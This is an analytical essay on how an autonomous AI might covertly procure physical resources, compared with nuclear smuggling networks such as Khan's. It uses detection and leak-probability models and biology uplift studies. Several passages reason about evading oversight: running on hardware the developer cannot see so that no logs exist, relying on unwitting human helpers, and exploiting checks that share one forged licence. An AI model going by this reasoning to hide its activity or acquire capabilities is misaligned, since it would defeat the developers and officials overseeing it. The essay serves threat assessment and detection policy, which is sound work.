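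Iraq sent its own engineers to question suppliers, and the buyers of the New Jersey chips sent people to open the boxes. An AI would have to rely on photographs, measurements and a helper's account. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test how well agents interpret raw laboratory results. OpenAI created them partly because everyday experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on pictures from scientific papers may miss. A helper's photograph of a second-hand machine would probably be ambiguous too.

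Records may be the AI's most serious weakness. Urs Tinner could erase drawings and take a hard disk home, but an agent that uses a hosted model leaves its plans and messages with the company that hosts the model. But those logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and in the App Store experiment nobody read them until afterwards. An AI running on hardware that its developer couldn't see would leave the developer no logs, though the sellers, banks and couriers would still have their own records.

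The evidence is better for the disadvantages than for the advantages, but much of it comes from two small businesses whose agents were not trying to hide and ran on models that newer ones have surpassed. Each new model is likely to be better at tracking orders and judging pictures. A more capable model would still lack a passport and a country, so those two disadvantages are the most likely to persist.

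### An unknown shopping list

Investigators of earlier networks also had the advantage of knowing roughly what the buyer needed. A country that wants to enrich uranium has to obtain centrifuge parts, and governments can list them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work like an export cartel and depend on scarce materials, plutonium and enriched uranium, for which AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, and smugglers already move them in large numbers. Klyman and Piliero think the comparison has some value because both technologies need a finite set of physical inputs. But they add that nuclear fuel and bomb material are fairly easy to tell apart, while the same AI system may help design a drug or a poison.

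Both articles discuss keeping AI from governments and companies, which is a different problem from keeping goods from an AI, but part of the objection still applies. Officials would struggle to draw up a list of goods to watch because nobody can say in advance whether an AI would use a specialised machine or ordinary tools and a rented room.

AI Frontiers argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI is useful by degrees. Physical capability is also useful by degrees. Libya's half-delivered centrifuge plant enriched nothing, but an AI that obtained half the servers it wanted could still use them. The record of failed weapons programmes may therefore understate an AI's chances.

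### Montgomery's forecast and a reply

Montgomery's argument that Khan slowed his customers down is part of a broader forecast that AI, 3D printing and remote sensing will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when new users get access to it; adoption, when they put it into production or wide use; integration, when existing systems are changed to fit it; and stabilization, when other governments try to contain or reverse its effects.

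A technology can stall at any of these stages. A new user may lack tacit knowledge or good engineers, or may have built a programme around another method. Other governments may respond with export controls, better monitoring or sabotage. Montgomery notes that sensitive nuclear technology passed between countries at least 14 times from 1958 to 2002, with limited success.

Montgomery's discussion of 3D printing shows how a technology that helps proliferators can also help those trying to stop them. Printing parts could let a programme avoid some suppliers and leave less waste for inspectors to find. But it takes skill, and the special metal powders it uses would give governments something new to watch for. A building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary ones. AI could speed up the design of parts, but it could also help analysts find the places that make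 them. He doesn't assume AI will be good at finding them, and cites a trial in which software searching news articles missed known proliferation risks.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that he relies too much on older technologies, which were mostly hardware. They argue that AI should be easier to adopt because most countries will already have people who know how to use commercial AI. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. They also think AI could pass on tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced staff through work that used to need specialists. Companies have a commercial reason to keep improving AI's scientific skills, whereas governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after Iraq and Khan.

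The record supports Allison and Herzog's view that governments act slowly. Britain's ban on inverters came late, and the American rule on category 3 licences stalled. On expertise, they and Montgomery can't both be right, because Montgomery's forecast depends heavily on tacit knowledge being hard to pass on, and they expect AI to make it much easier to pass on.

### A score for concealment and detection

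Allison and Herzog turn their argument into a Relative Advantage Index, which is concealment minus detection:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In Allison and Herzog's index, P(t) is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme in year t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to find it. The index is P(t) − D(t), so a negative score means that detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30. They did not measure these values, which have no unit, but chose them to express the common view that detection now has a clear lead. They present the index as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

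They then let concealment grow along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection rises in steps. In their slowest scenario, concealment at first doubles about every three years and overtakes detection after a little more than six years. They also assume that some country attempts a secret weapons programme once every 20 years on average. In one variant, attempts become up to four times as frequent when concealment is far ahead of detection, because more countries are tempted. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

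| AI progress (initial doubling time) | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more countries tempted | Large upgrades, more countries tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (3 years) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can cope with slow or moderate AI progress but not with the fastest. If progress is that fast, they argue, governments would do more good by restricting the technology itself or by giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

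These conclusions depend closely on the chosen numbers. In the fastest scenario, concealment climbs towards 120, but even the large upgrades raise detection only to 82, so detection is bound to fall behind. In the slowest scenario, the large upgrades keep detection narrowly ahead for all ten years. By the same equation, concealment would catch up about four months later unless detection improved again, so the "under 1%" depends heavily on ending the calculation at ten years.

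Allison and Herzog tested how sensitive their results are. For example, the risk more than doubles when the score for how strongly countries are tempted rises from 1 to 5. They also found that when concealment is growing fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years does more good than doubling its size. This result about timing seems the most useful, because it depends less on the exact scores and fits the history, in which most new rules came after the purchases they might have stopped.

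The index doesn't give the odds for an AI principal. Allison and Herzog model countries whose own designers use AI as a tool, and they exclude autonomous AI systems with their own goals. A country has territory, a budget and staff, so an AI acting alone would presumably start from a different score, and nobody has proposed one.

### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical test of the claim about expertise. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five biology tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory.

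Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). Both groups did worse than expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists who predicted the results beforehand. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

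So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best interpretation is that AI helped modestly, though the data don't rule out that it had no benefit.

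AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), recalls that one OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But participants in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something with one's hands.

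A newer analysis suggests that the participants' lack of lab skill was not the whole problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND. In the original count for one task, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, about 21 per cent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, and 41 per cent of those succeeded. The AI had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

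This result shifts the evidence towards Allison and Herzog's view, because developers can fix wrong advice more easily than a lack of practice. It isn't conclusive, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only the newer models' advice, not what novices could do with it.

Current agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records, with the laboratory's choice removed. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. An experienced technician could provide such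 a hint, but someone hired for a simple job probably couldn't.

The same gap appears in ordinary science. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Google and Google DeepMind develop AI, so they have little reason to understate its usefulness. The finding fits Montgomery's distinction between getting a technology and building it into existing work.

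None of this research tests procurement. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, the steps at which sellers and officials could notice something suspicious. Their participants also decided for themselves what to ask the AI, whereas an AI principal would give the instructions. That might work better, but the people following the instructions would have less reason to persist than the study's volunteers, who attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions.

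### Adding up small chances

An acquisition with many steps gives many people a chance to notice it. If each of n steps has the same chance q of attracting someone's attention, and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1, a single step goes unnoticed 90 per cent of the time. Five steps all go unnoticed 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so the chance that someone notices at least one is 41 per cent. For 30 steps, that chance is 96 per cent. This suggests that a large project, such as Libya's order for a centrifuge plant, would be much harder to hide than the purchase of one machine.

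The value of q is invented, and the totals depend heavily on it. If each step had only a 2 per cent chance of attracting attention, they would be about 10 and 45 per cent. Nobody has good data on the real figure, which surely differs between a chip manufacturer and a landlord.

Assuming that checks are independent is a bigger problem, because several checks often rely on the same evidence. Suppose 30 suppliers all look at copies of one forged licence, and the forgery has a 90 per cent chance of fooling everyone and a 10 per cent chance of fooling no one. Each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of spotting it, but the chance that at least one does is also 10 per cent, rather than the 96 per cent it would be if the checks were independent. Adding a 31st supplier would not raise that chance, but one call to the regulator would raise it a great deal, because the regulator's records are separate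 evidence.

Links between checks can also make detection more likely. One operation can lead investigators to another, as Didenko's did to Chapman's. If a bank, a courier and a landlord could share information, signs too weak to report separately might be enough together. The formula leaves this out as well, since it treats the steps as independent.

The formula also leaves out whether anyone acts on what they notice. Several people noticed Khan before he left the Netherlands, but nobody stopped him. If q = 0.1 and only one warning in ten leads to action, the chance of action at each step is 1 per cent. Over 30 steps that gives a 26 per cent chance of action, compared with a 96 per cent chance of being noticed. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours complained repeatedly, so acting on those warnings would probably have mattered more than getting additional ones.

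### Fifty people and fifteen years

A network can also come to light because one of its members talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of such leaks to test whether people could have kept secrets as large as a faked moon landing. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident, the chance of exposure within t years is:

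L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American doctors left men's syphilis untreated. He used high figures for the number of people who knew, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak. The lowest result was p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year. The highest, from the FBI case, was 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

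Roughly 50 people understood what the Khan network was selling over the roughly 15 years from its first deal with Iran to the seizure of the *BBC China*. With the low value of p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from the network is about 0.02 per cent in any one year and about 0.3 per cent over 15 years. With the high value, the 15-year chance is about 17 per cent. For a leak over that period to be as likely as not, p would have to be about one in a thousand, roughly four times the highest estimate.

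The low result doesn't mean the exposure was a fluke. Grimes counted only leaks that start inside and deliberately excluded discovery by outsiders, which is mainly how the Khan network came to light. Intelligence agencies went looking for it and apparently recruited some of its members. Those informants were insiders, but the agencies approached them first, and a smuggler approached by the CIA is much more likely to talk than an average employee of the National Security Agency.

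In a *Correction* that March, Grimes changed the formula for groups whose size varies, which doesn't affect the sum for a constant 50 people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restated the corrected model five years later. The model has other limits. It treats leaks as independent events, but in a smuggling network, one arrest may lead several other people to talk. Grimes also estimated p only from secrets that got out, so his estimates could be too high for secrets in general.

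An AI principal would fit the model even less well. N counts the people who know the secret, and an AI's helpers might all believe they were working for an ordinary business. The formula would then give a leak probability of zero, but people can reveal a scheme they don't understand. The warehouse representative in New Jersey apparently had no part in the smuggling plan, but still gave federal agents useful evidence when they asked.
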